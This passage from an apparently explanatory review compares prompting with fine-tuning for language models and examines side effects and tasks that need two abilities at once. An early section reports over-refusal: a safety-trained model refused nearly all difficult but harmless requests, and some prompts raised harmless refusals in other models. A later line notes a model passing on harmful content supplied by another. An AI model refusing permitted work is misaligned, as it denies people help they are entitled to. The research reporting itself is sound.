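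Each test included 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Fifty of the harmless ones were particularly easy to mistake for harmful, such as a question about how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's own spam filter. The student ran each test three times, sampling new questions each time.

All the prompts greatly increased DeepSeek's refusals of harmful requests, and suitable ones brought it to within 5% of RealSafe. RealSafe refused 98 to 100% of the 50 difficult harmless requests, and DeepSeek refused only about half as many. On the other harmless requests, DeepSeek refused between a fifth and a tenth as many as RealSafe.

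These results favor the prompt, but they come from two models with different origins. DeepSeek built its model from Qwen3-8B, while RealSafe came from Llama 3.1 8B. The student didn't test the Llama version without its safety training, so some of RealSafe's excessive caution may have predated that training. The experiment also covers only one example of safety training, and other training might have caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

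The student also gave both models 100 multiple-choice questions to see whether the prompts harmed other abilities. A token limit often cut DeepSeek off before it could answer, so the two models' scores on this test aren't comparable. The samples were also small, so chance could explain many of the differences between prompts, though it is unlikely to explain a difference between refusing half of the difficult requests and refusing nearly all of them.

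The prompts also had side effects. The shortest one made DeepSeek refuse noticeably more harmless requests than with no prompt, perhaps because its vague wording encouraged caution. In another test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompts increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The prompts had much less effect on RealSafe's refusals of harmless requests, so a deployer may not be able to correct an overcautious model with instructions like these.

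### Uneven gains in law

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *LexGenius*, compared prompting, SFT and RL on the same four models. Their test consists of multiple-choice questions on Chinese law and covers 20 abilities in seven areas. They set aside 64 questions for each ability and used the other 7,105 for training. These are the changes for two of the models, in percentage points:

| Area | 1.5B: prompt | 1.5B: SFT | 1.5B: RL | 7B: prompt | 7B: SFT | 7B: RL |
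|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding laws | −1.6 | +5.7 | +9.9 | −1.6 | −6.3 | −5.2 |
| Legal reasoning | +1.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.6 |
| Applying laws to cases | 0.0 | −4.2 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −10.9 | −6.8 |
| Legal ethics | +1.6 | +3.9 | +6.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 | −5.5 |
| Legal language | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +4.7 |
| Law and society | +3.6 | +8.9 | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.1 | −6.3 |
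| Judicial practice | +0.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Average | +0.9 | +3.0 | +4.0 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training helped the smaller one on average but harmed the larger one, which had started about 10 points higher. Both became worse at applying laws to cases, including choosing the relevant provisions and combining laws from different fields. After supervised fine-tuning, all four models scored between 31% and 34% in this area.

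Many of the other changes could be due to chance. Each area has 128 to 256 test questions. If 30% of the answers flip between right and wrong, the standard error of a change is about 3 to 5 points. For a single ability, with 64 questions, it is nearly 7 points, so the test can't reliably show which of the 20 abilities improved.

The prompt changed little, but it was a weak test of prompting. It told the models to think step by step but also to answer with a single letter, so the Qwen2.5 models had no room to write out any steps. A prompt that barely affects the target capability is likely to have small side effects too.

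SFT made little difference to the other two models, from the Qwen3 family, when compared with their untrained scores on the full set of questions. With a plain prompt and no training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 53.6% on that set and the 8-billion-weight model scored 55.9%. In the SFT comparison, the same models started at 29.3% and 27.9% and rose to 51.3% and 56.8%, which makes them seem to have gained far more than the rest. Those starting scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so they probably reflect a fault in how the models answered or how the researchers scored them.

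Liu and colleagues trained each model on all 20 abilities at once, so a fall in one area means that training failed to improve part of its target, perhaps because the areas competed with one another. The experiment included no tests outside law, so it can't show what either method did to abilities such as arithmetic or French.

### A catalogue in the prompt or in the weights

An agent needs to know which tools it can call, and a deployer can either describe them in every prompt or train the model to remember them. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, using Gemma 4 E4B and a catalogue of 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. For each request, the model had to plan which tools to use and in what order.

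With the catalogue in its prompt, Gemma scored 0.47 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well its chosen tools matched those in a reference plan. After LoRA training on about 1,700 examples, it scored about 0.64 and 0.65 in two runs without the catalogue. Removing the catalogue also shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

Training made the model worse at other things. Gemma's score on 100 general multiple-choice questions fell from 84% to 67%. It missed 21 questions it had previously got right and got 4 right that it had previously missed. The standard error of the change is just under 5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With a smaller adapter, the score was 69%, only two questions higher. Qwen3-4B fell from 75% to 46% after the same training.

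Shemla and colleagues report no general score for the model with the catalogue in its prompt. About 2,200 tokens of tool descriptions might make a small model worse at answering a geography question, but a deployer could leave them out of requests that don't need tools.

The two methods also received different information. The prompt described the tools, while most of the training examples were worked plans showing how to use them. When the researchers trained Gemma only on facts about the tools, an AI judge gave its plans an average of 2.59 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for the model with the catalogue in its prompt. Training on plans alone raised this to 3.90. Fine-tuning's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the worked plans, and including a few of them in the prompt would have made the comparison fairer. The test had only 30 requests, and two training runs with the same settings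 scored 3.60 and 3.88.

### Optimising the prompt and the weights together

A deployer can also combine the two methods, putting details of the task in the prompt so that the weights need to change less. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called Fast-Slow Training. It starts by running GEPA on the current model and keeping four or eight good prompts. For the next six steps of RL, the model answers each question with each of these prompts. GEPA then improves the prompts for the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

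The comparison with RL alone mostly used Qwen3-8B. The combined method reached RL's best score in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output (CodeIO) and checking claims against several documents (HoVer-hard). In mathematics, it needed about 70% as many. Curves fitted to the results also level off higher with the combined method, at 47.4% versus 43.0% on CodeIO and 25.0% versus 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

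How much the prompt contributed depended on the task. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights with the optimised prompt scored 21.2%. The trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, and the original weights with the optimised prompt scored 10.6%. In mathematics, almost all the gain came from the weights. A deployer who uses this method and later rewrites the prompt could therefore lose much of the gain on some tasks and almost none on others. Simple distillation of the prompt's benefit into the weights worked less well than continuing to optimise both.

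There is weaker evidence that the combination reduces side effects. At the same target score, the combined method's model had a KL divergence from the original up to 70% lower than with RL alone, but it only matched RL on tests of other tasks. Those tests compared the last version from RL with an earlier version from the combined method, because the combined method had reached the same target score in fewer steps. Tiwari and colleagues ran the tests without the optimised prompts, so the results don't show how the prompts affect other tasks.

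The combined method's clearest benefit was in learning a new task afterwards, which tests of existing abilities would miss. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics with RL and then on HoVer-hard, its HoVer-hard score fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics by the combined method then learned HoVer-hard about as well as the original model did. The sudden collapse could partly reflect an unstable training run, and the difference was smaller when the first task was physics, with final scores of 24.2% and 19.9%.

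Part of the benefit may come from training with several prompts, because Shi and colleagues found that the wording of a training prompt strongly affects forgetting. *WHALE* (2026) extends joint optimisation to the model's harness, the program around the model that manages its prompts and tools.

### What each study held equal

None of these studies gives the same model equally good information through a prompt and through training and then tests both versions on the same broad set of other capabilities.

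| Study | Held equal | Different or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Test questions and judge; the model, when comparing LoRA with hand-written prompts | GEPA and LoRA used different models; LoRA training had no ordinary cancer questions; no tests of unrelated abilities |
| Harvard refusal experiment | Sources of the test questions; the set of system prompts | Different original models; no score for the Llama version before safety training; token limit affected one model more |
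| Liu and colleagues | Models and test questions; training questions for SFT and RL | Prompt allowed only a one-letter answer; doubtful starting scores for Qwen3; no tests outside law |
| Shemla and colleagues | Model and the 30 test requests | Only the trained model learned from worked plans; no general test with the catalogue in the prompt |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Starting model, target tasks and RL method | Other tasks tested at different points in training and without the optimised prompts; no such tests for GEPA alone |

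## What happens on tasks that need two capabilities at once?

Suppose a customer writes to the shop in French to ask how much she will get back for her lamps. This is a cross-capability task because a useful reply needs both correct arithmetic and correct French. A change that improves the assistant's arithmetic but damages its French could leave this customer worse off, even if its arithmetic score rises more than its French score falls.

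Suppose the model gets the arithmetic right in 80% of its replies and the French right in 60%. The share of replies with both right can't exceed the smaller of the two, 60%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it is the product of the two, 48%. The true figure could be lower still if doing both at once makes each harder.

How much a deployer gains from improving each ability depends on how the two combine. For example, a model that answers refund questions in French might score 80% on arithmetic and 60% on French. If the weaker ability alone sets the combined score, better arithmetic doesn't help until French reaches 80%. If the combined score is the product of the two, 10 more points of French add 8 points to it, and 10 more points of arithmetic add 6.

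### The CrossEval study

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares single abilities with pairs of them. Its benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven abilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, and working with long texts) and seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning or Spanish with image recognition. Each of the 14 sets has 100 questions. One question asks how total rainfall in Tokyo has changed over the past ten years, so the model has to search the web and then analyse what it finds.

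Many of the questions have no single right answer. For each one, the researchers collected three sample answers and had two experts rate each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then rated new answers on the same scale, with the rated samples for comparison. On answers that people had already rated, its ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.70. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

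Zhong and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2024. When a model's scores on two single abilities differed by more than 3 points, they called the lower-scoring ability the weaker one. This gave 58 scores on tasks that needed both a stronger and a weaker ability. Of these, 38 were lower than both single-ability scores, and 20 were between the two but closer to the weaker ability's score. The researchers call this pattern the "Law of the Weakest Link".

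### What the paired scores can show

As the arithmetic above shows, a model should score no higher on a task that needs two abilities than it does on the weaker ability alone. We can learn something more about language models from this pattern only if the tests of single and paired abilities are equally hard. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, but acknowledge that making scores for different abilities comparable needs more research.

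The results suggest that the tests were not equally hard. All 11 scores for coding with long texts were below the scores for either capability alone, but these tasks involve whole code repositories and would be hard even for a model that was good at both. All six scores for pairs with tool use were higher than the model's score for tool use alone, which shouldn't happen if the paired tasks need the same skill at the same difficulty. The test of tool use alone mostly involves looking up current or obscure facts, while tool use with coding mostly means running code.

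Another problem with the Spanish pairs is that the researchers made the questions by translating the English reasoning and image questions. In all 25 cases with a clear gap, Spanish was the stronger ability, so the "weakest link" was the test that the questions came from. A model that reads Spanish well should score about the same on the translated questions as on the originals.

The results also depend on the judge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 48 paired scores came from cases where one ability was clearly weaker than the other. Of these, 24 were below both single scores, 18 were nearer the weaker one, and 6 were nearer the stronger one. Paired scores still tended to be close to the weaker ability's score, but less consistently.

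### Raising one ability with a system prompt

Zhong and colleagues also tested what happens when a system prompt improves one ability. They chose two models with especially low paired scores, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and produced three prompts for each, one each for reasoning, image recognition and Spanish. GPT-4o wrote each prompt by going through the 100 questions for the target ability one at a time, with the model's answer and the judge's criticism. After each question, it could add, replace or revise a principle in a list of up to ten, or leave the list unchanged. Gemini's reasoning prompt has separate principles for mathematics, finance, experiments and ethics, among other subjects.

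These are the scores without a system prompt and the changes with each one, in points:

| Model | Prompt | Reasoning | Image | Spanish | Image + reasoning | Spanish + reasoning | Spanish + image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | None (score) | 56.8 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 49.9 | 57.8 | 52.9 |
| | Reasoning | +2.85 | −0.99 | +0.25 | −3.46 | +1.24 | −0.74 |
| | Image | −1.36 | +3.71 | −2.97 | +4.58 | −0.25 | +2.23 |
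| | Spanish | −1.61 | +2.59 | −0.74 | +0.25 | −0.99 | +0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None (score) | 63.3 | 56.8 | 70.1 | 51.7 | 65.1 | 53.1 |
| | Reasoning | +3.46 | +5.69 | +1.24 | +2.72 | +1.49 | +5.94 |
| | Image | −3.34 | +6.19 | −0.62 | −0.13 | −2.97 | +8.66 |
| | Spanish | −1.86 | +5.08 | −0.99 | +0.86 | −0.24 | +5.32 |

Haiku's results on image questions that need reasoning fit the weakest-link idea well. The reasoning prompt improved reasoning, Haiku's stronger ability, by 2.85 points, but image recognition, its weaker one, fell slightly and the paired score fell by 3.46. The image prompt improved image recognition, and the paired score rose by 4.58 even though reasoning got worse.

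In 10 of the 18 paired results, one of the two abilities rose while the other fell. In nine of those ten, the paired score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. But the weaker ability was image recognition in all ten cases, so the results can't show whether the paired score followed it because it was weaker or because these tasks would depend on image recognition even if it were the stronger ability. Five of the ten cases are image questions translated into Spanish. In another, the paired score rose by only 0.25 points, one step in the rating of one question.

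The questions that combine images with reasoning are a better test, because the researchers wrote them separately. Gemini's results on these questions don't fit the idea that the paired score follows the weaker ability. The image prompt raised Gemini's weaker ability by 6.19 points, but the paired score hardly moved. The reasoning prompt, which raised both abilities, gave the highest paired score. Even for Haiku, a 1-point fall in image recognition is a doubtful explanation for a 3.5-point fall in the paired score.

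### How specific the prompts were

Zhong and colleagues wanted prompts that would change one ability without significantly affecting the others, but the table shows that their prompts didn't do this. Regardless of direction, the target ability changed by an average of 3.0 points across both models, and the other single abilities by 2.3. Both Spanish prompts slightly lowered the Spanish score they were meant to raise.

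All three of Gemini's prompts raised its image score by 5 to 6 points, so that gain can't have come from advice about images. The reasoning prompt included an instruction to disregard the prompt's principles when a question didn't require reasoning. Perhaps any long list of principles made Gemini's answers more careful, or longer or better organised in a way the judge preferred. A deployer who had tried only the image prompt would have attributed the whole gain to its advice about images.

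Chance could explain many of the smaller changes. If a question's rating typically changes by about one step from one version to the next, the standard error for 100 questions is about 2.5 points. By that estimate, only Gemini's gains on image questions, in English and in Spanish, are clearly larger than chance would produce. The measured gains on the target abilities are probably too high, because GPT-4o wrote each prompt from the same 100 questions that the researchers used to test that prompt.

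The experiment is weak evidence for a general rule that the weaker of two abilities limits performance on a task that needs both. It is stronger evidence that a prompt written for one ability can change others almost as much, and that testing only the targeted ability isn't enough to predict the prompt's effect on a combined task.

### More than one weak link

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, tested a similar idea on teams of AI agents. Five agents acted as a software company, with roles such as architect, engineer and tester. The researchers replaced one member at a time with a weaker model, then several together, adding one each time. A team with several weak members usually did worse than a team with any one of them alone, and multiplying their separate effects gave a good estimate of the result. The effect also depended on the weak member's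 role. A weak engineer caused the project to fail, while a weak project manager only made it worse.

This is only an analogy, because different agents did the work and one model's abilities may interact differently. Still, it suggests that a deployer who improves only the weakest ability could miss much of the possible gain. Scoring two abilities on the same reply is a more direct test.

### Better mathematics, worse instruction following

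Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built such a test, MathIF. Each of its 420 mathematics problems has one to three rules about the form of the answer, such as using no commas or writing only in lower case. A program checks whether the answer follows the rules, so the researchers can score correctness and compliance separately. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best followed all the rules on only 50.7% of the problems. Most models also solved fewer problems when the rules were present.

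Training models for mathematics made them worse at following rules. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions, its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of its MathIF replies that followed every rule fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the mathematics score to 28.4% and lowered the MathIF share to 10.5%. Three other models also followed every rule less often after either kind of training, but the drops were about 2 points or less.

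The researchers also tried the reverse, giving up some correctness for compliance, by repeating the rules at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it answered. Compliance in Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the share of replies that are both correct and compliant would rise from about 31% to 38%. For a much smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, the same estimate falls slightly, from 5.4% to 4.8%, because that model lost more correctness and gained less compliance.

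Rules about the reasoning itself are even harder for models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open-weight reasoning models on rules about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts, and compliance fell as the problems became harder.

### Showing the fine-tuned answer to the original model

A deployer who has both the original model and a fine-tuned version can try to use the strengths of each. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a way to do this without more training:

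1. The fine-tuned model answers the question.
2. The original model receives the question, that answer, and instructions to treat it as a candidate. For mathematics and code, the instructions say to return the answer unchanged unless it contains a concrete error or breaks an explicit requirement.
3. The original model writes the final reply.

For the refund question in French, the fine-tuned model might give the right total in English. The original model could then write the reply in French with the same total.

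The researchers tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialised in mathematics, eight in code, and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. These are the average results on two tests that need two abilities at once, in per cent:

| Test | Requirement | Original | Fine-tuned | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MathIF) | Correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
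| | All format rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| | Both | 21.1 | 15.1 | 30.7 |
| Code (LiveCodeBenchIF) | Program passes its tests | 17.3 | 53.8 | 51.2 |
| | Exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 | 31.1 |
| | Both | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20.7 |

In mathematics, fine-tuning raised correctness by 24 points, but the share of replies that were both correct and in the required format fell from 21.1% to 15.1%. In code, fine-tuning also made the models worse at following the format rule, but the share of replies that met both requirements more than doubled.

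The difference between mathematics and code is roughly what the product rule predicts. If A₀ and A₁ are the scores for correctness before and after fine-tuning, and B₀ and B₁ the scores for following the rules, joint success J should change by a factor of about

J₁/J₀ ≈ (A₁/A₀) × (B₁/B₀).

For mathematics, the calculated factor is 1.60 × 0.43, or 0.68, so the loss outweighs the gain. The measured factor was 0.72. For code, the calculated factor is 3.11 × 0.61, or 1.89, and the measured factor was 2.4. The gain outweighs the loss for code because the original models were so poor at the programming problems.

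In mathematics, the product of the two average scores is also close to the measured success rate. It is 20.3% for the original models, 13.8% for the fine-tuned ones and 29.3% for the combined method, all within 1.5 points of the measured figures. The lower of the two scores would give 40.6%, 21.3% and 45.8%. In code, the measured figures are up to 5 points higher than the product, so correct programs were somewhat more likely than incorrect ones to have the right number of comments.

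### What the combined method adds

Routing each question to one of the two models is simpler, but it can't combine their abilities in a single reply. The researchers compared the combined method with an ideal router, which always picks the better of the two models' replies. No real router could reliably identify the better reply. The combined method met both requirements in 30.7% of mathematics problems and 20.7% of code problems, compared with 27.2% and 18.7% for the ideal router.

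In one example, the models had to find a polynomial remainder and write the whole answer in lower case. The original model used lower case but made an arithmetic mistake. The fine-tuned model found the right remainder, −13x + 3, but used capital letters. When given the fine-tuned model's answer, the original model kept the calculation and changed the capitals to lower case.

The nutrition models are closer to the shop's problem. They were trained on 40,000 English descriptions of meals and tested on descriptions in other languages. Fine-tuning reduced the average error from 85.6 to 59.6, but the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The combined method had an average error of 63.6, with 73.7% of replies in the right language. The fine-tuned models also tended to invent a meal when the input had nothing to do with food, and the combined method almost eliminated this.

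A fine-tuned model can also pass its estimates to a model that the deployer can't fine-tune, which then writes the final reply. On English meals, Gemini 3.5 Flash alone had an average error of 17.4, and a fine-tuned version of the much smaller Qwen3-4B had 16.5. With Qwen's estimates, Gemini's error fell to 14.1.

### The Bayesian argument

The paper explains the method with a Bayesian account of how a model infers its task from the prompt. Let θ stand for a domain, such as nutrition or mathematics. The original model's probability for a reply y to a question x is

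p(y|x) = Σ_θ p(θ|x) p(y|x,θ),

where p(θ|x) is the weight it gives to each domain. Showing it the fine-tuned answer z and the instructions I changes the weights to p(θ|x,z,I), but leaves its behaviour within each domain the same.

Suppose the model would already give ideal replies, with the distribution p*(y|x), if it put all its weight on the right domain. If the fine-tuned answer raises that domain's weight to at least 1 − ε, then for every reply

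p(y|x,z,I) ≥ (1 − ε) p*(y|x),

because the other domains can only add probability. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the distance from the ideal:

KL(p*‖p) ≤ −log(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, the distance is at most about 0.11. By a similar argument, the error on questions outside the fine-tuned model's subject grows by at most −log(1 − ρ) if the added answer reduces each domain's weight by no more than a fraction ρ.

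These results depend on strong assumptions. The theory assumes that the original model can already give ideal replies in the fine-tuned model's subject, so it covers answers that help the original model use a skill it already has, not answers that supply missing information. It also assumes that a useful answer shifts the weights far enough and an irrelevant one doesn't, which is much of what needs explaining. Finally, it assigns each question to a single domain, so it gives no guarantee for questions that need two abilities at once.

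A simpler explanation is that copying a correct solution and fixing its format is easier than solving the problem. The effect of the instructions fits this explanation. The mathematics prompt repeats the original task at the end, and when the researchers removed the repetition, compliance with the format rules fell from 45.8% to 36.1% while correctness hardly changed.

A second attempt alone does not explain the benefit. When the original nutrition models received their own first answers instead of the fine-tuned ones, their error on English meals stayed about the same. When the fine-tuned models received their own answers, they still replied in the wrong language. In one nutrition model, the fine-tuned answer received 37% of the attention paid to the prompt when the question was about food, and 15% when it wasn't. This suggests the original model makes less use of irrelevant answers, although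 attention alone doesn't show what determined the reply.

### Costs and failures of the second pass

The combined method needs two models and two passes, and the customer has to wait for both. The second pass adds relatively few tokens when the fine-tuned model reasons at length. On MathIF, the first pass produced an average of 6,833 tokens and the second only 342. For English meals, the first produced 415 and the second 823, so the total was about three times as long as the fine-tuned answer alone. The shop's refund replies are short, so the increase would probably be closer to the one for meals. These counts exclude the longer prompt that the second pass has to process.

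A small original model can lose information that the fine-tuned answer contained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned only the boxed final answer, which broke rules that required a particular word or highlighted sections. Compliance with this model was 7.5 points below the original model's own, compared with 1.8 points below for 32-billion-parameter models.

As a fallback, the original model answers alone if the fine-tuned model runs out of tokens, repeats itself excessively or writes an answer too long to include. This happened in 3.7% of cases on MathIF, too few to explain the improvement. The original model tends to rely on the answer it receives, and in a separate test it passed on most of the harmful content that another model supplied.

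The method is useful only when fine-tuning has caused a loss worth repairing. In 11 models that other teams had trained further with RL, compliance with instructions had fallen by an average of only 0.2 points, so the researchers didn't apply the method to them.

### When skills don't combine

In some tests, models do much worse on combined tasks than multiplying their success rates on the separate parts would predict. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) gave models tasks on web pages built from three to eight familiar components. With three components, Qwen3-8B succeeded 85% of the time. If each component carried the same independent risk of failure, its success rate with eight would be 0.85^(8/3), or about 65%, but it was 19%. For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation predicts 92%, but the measured rate was 46%. The paper's method raised these rates to 61% and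 88% respectively, close to the predictions.

A model can also solve every part of a problem and still fail the whole. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found this in 33 to 48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. About a quarter of these cases were grading errors, and excluding them lowers the range to 24 to 37%. In one family, a model solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight, even though it was given a plan and the answers to both steps. *STaD* (2026) separates models that can't do the individual steps from those that can do them but can't combine them. More practice on the steps would probably help the first group more than the second.

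*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested pairs of separately trained skills. Each skill was a block of 20 trained input vectors, which the model processes like words in a prompt while its own weights stay fixed. Some blocks taught a model to edit a name or a total in a record. The researchers considered only pairs in which each skill worked at least 90% of the time alone, so the product rule predicts at least 81% success for the pair. With both blocks in one prompt, the three models succeeded in only 1 to 8% of cases on average. When the model applied one skill, wrote out the result and then applied the other in a second call, it succeeded in at least 99% of cases.

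Training skills together improved their combined performance, but mostly with the exact blocks used in training. In two models that transformed strings of digits, skills trained alongside fixed partner blocks reached median scores of 98.0% and 95.3% when combined with those partners. The scores fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced the partners with other blocks that did the same job equally well alone. A deployer who retrains one skill may therefore break combinations that used to work, even if the new version does well when tested alone.

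Fixing how two skills combine can also damage the skills themselves. When the researchers adjusted one block using eight examples of the combined digit task, that block's median accuracy on its original task fell to between 1% and 23%. Training on the original task at the same time kept it at 89 to 99%, but took twice as many examples.

Written instructions were easier to combine than trained blocks, at least in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion weights. The researchers replaced each record-editing block with a written procedure and two worked examples. When the two edits changed different fields, such as a name and a total, 16 of 18 pairs did about as well in one call as in two, whereas the trained blocks had failed in all 18. When both edits changed the total and their order mattered, all six pairs still did significantly worse in one call. A refund with a discount and a late-return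 fee poses the same problem, because the total can depend on which one the assistant applies first.
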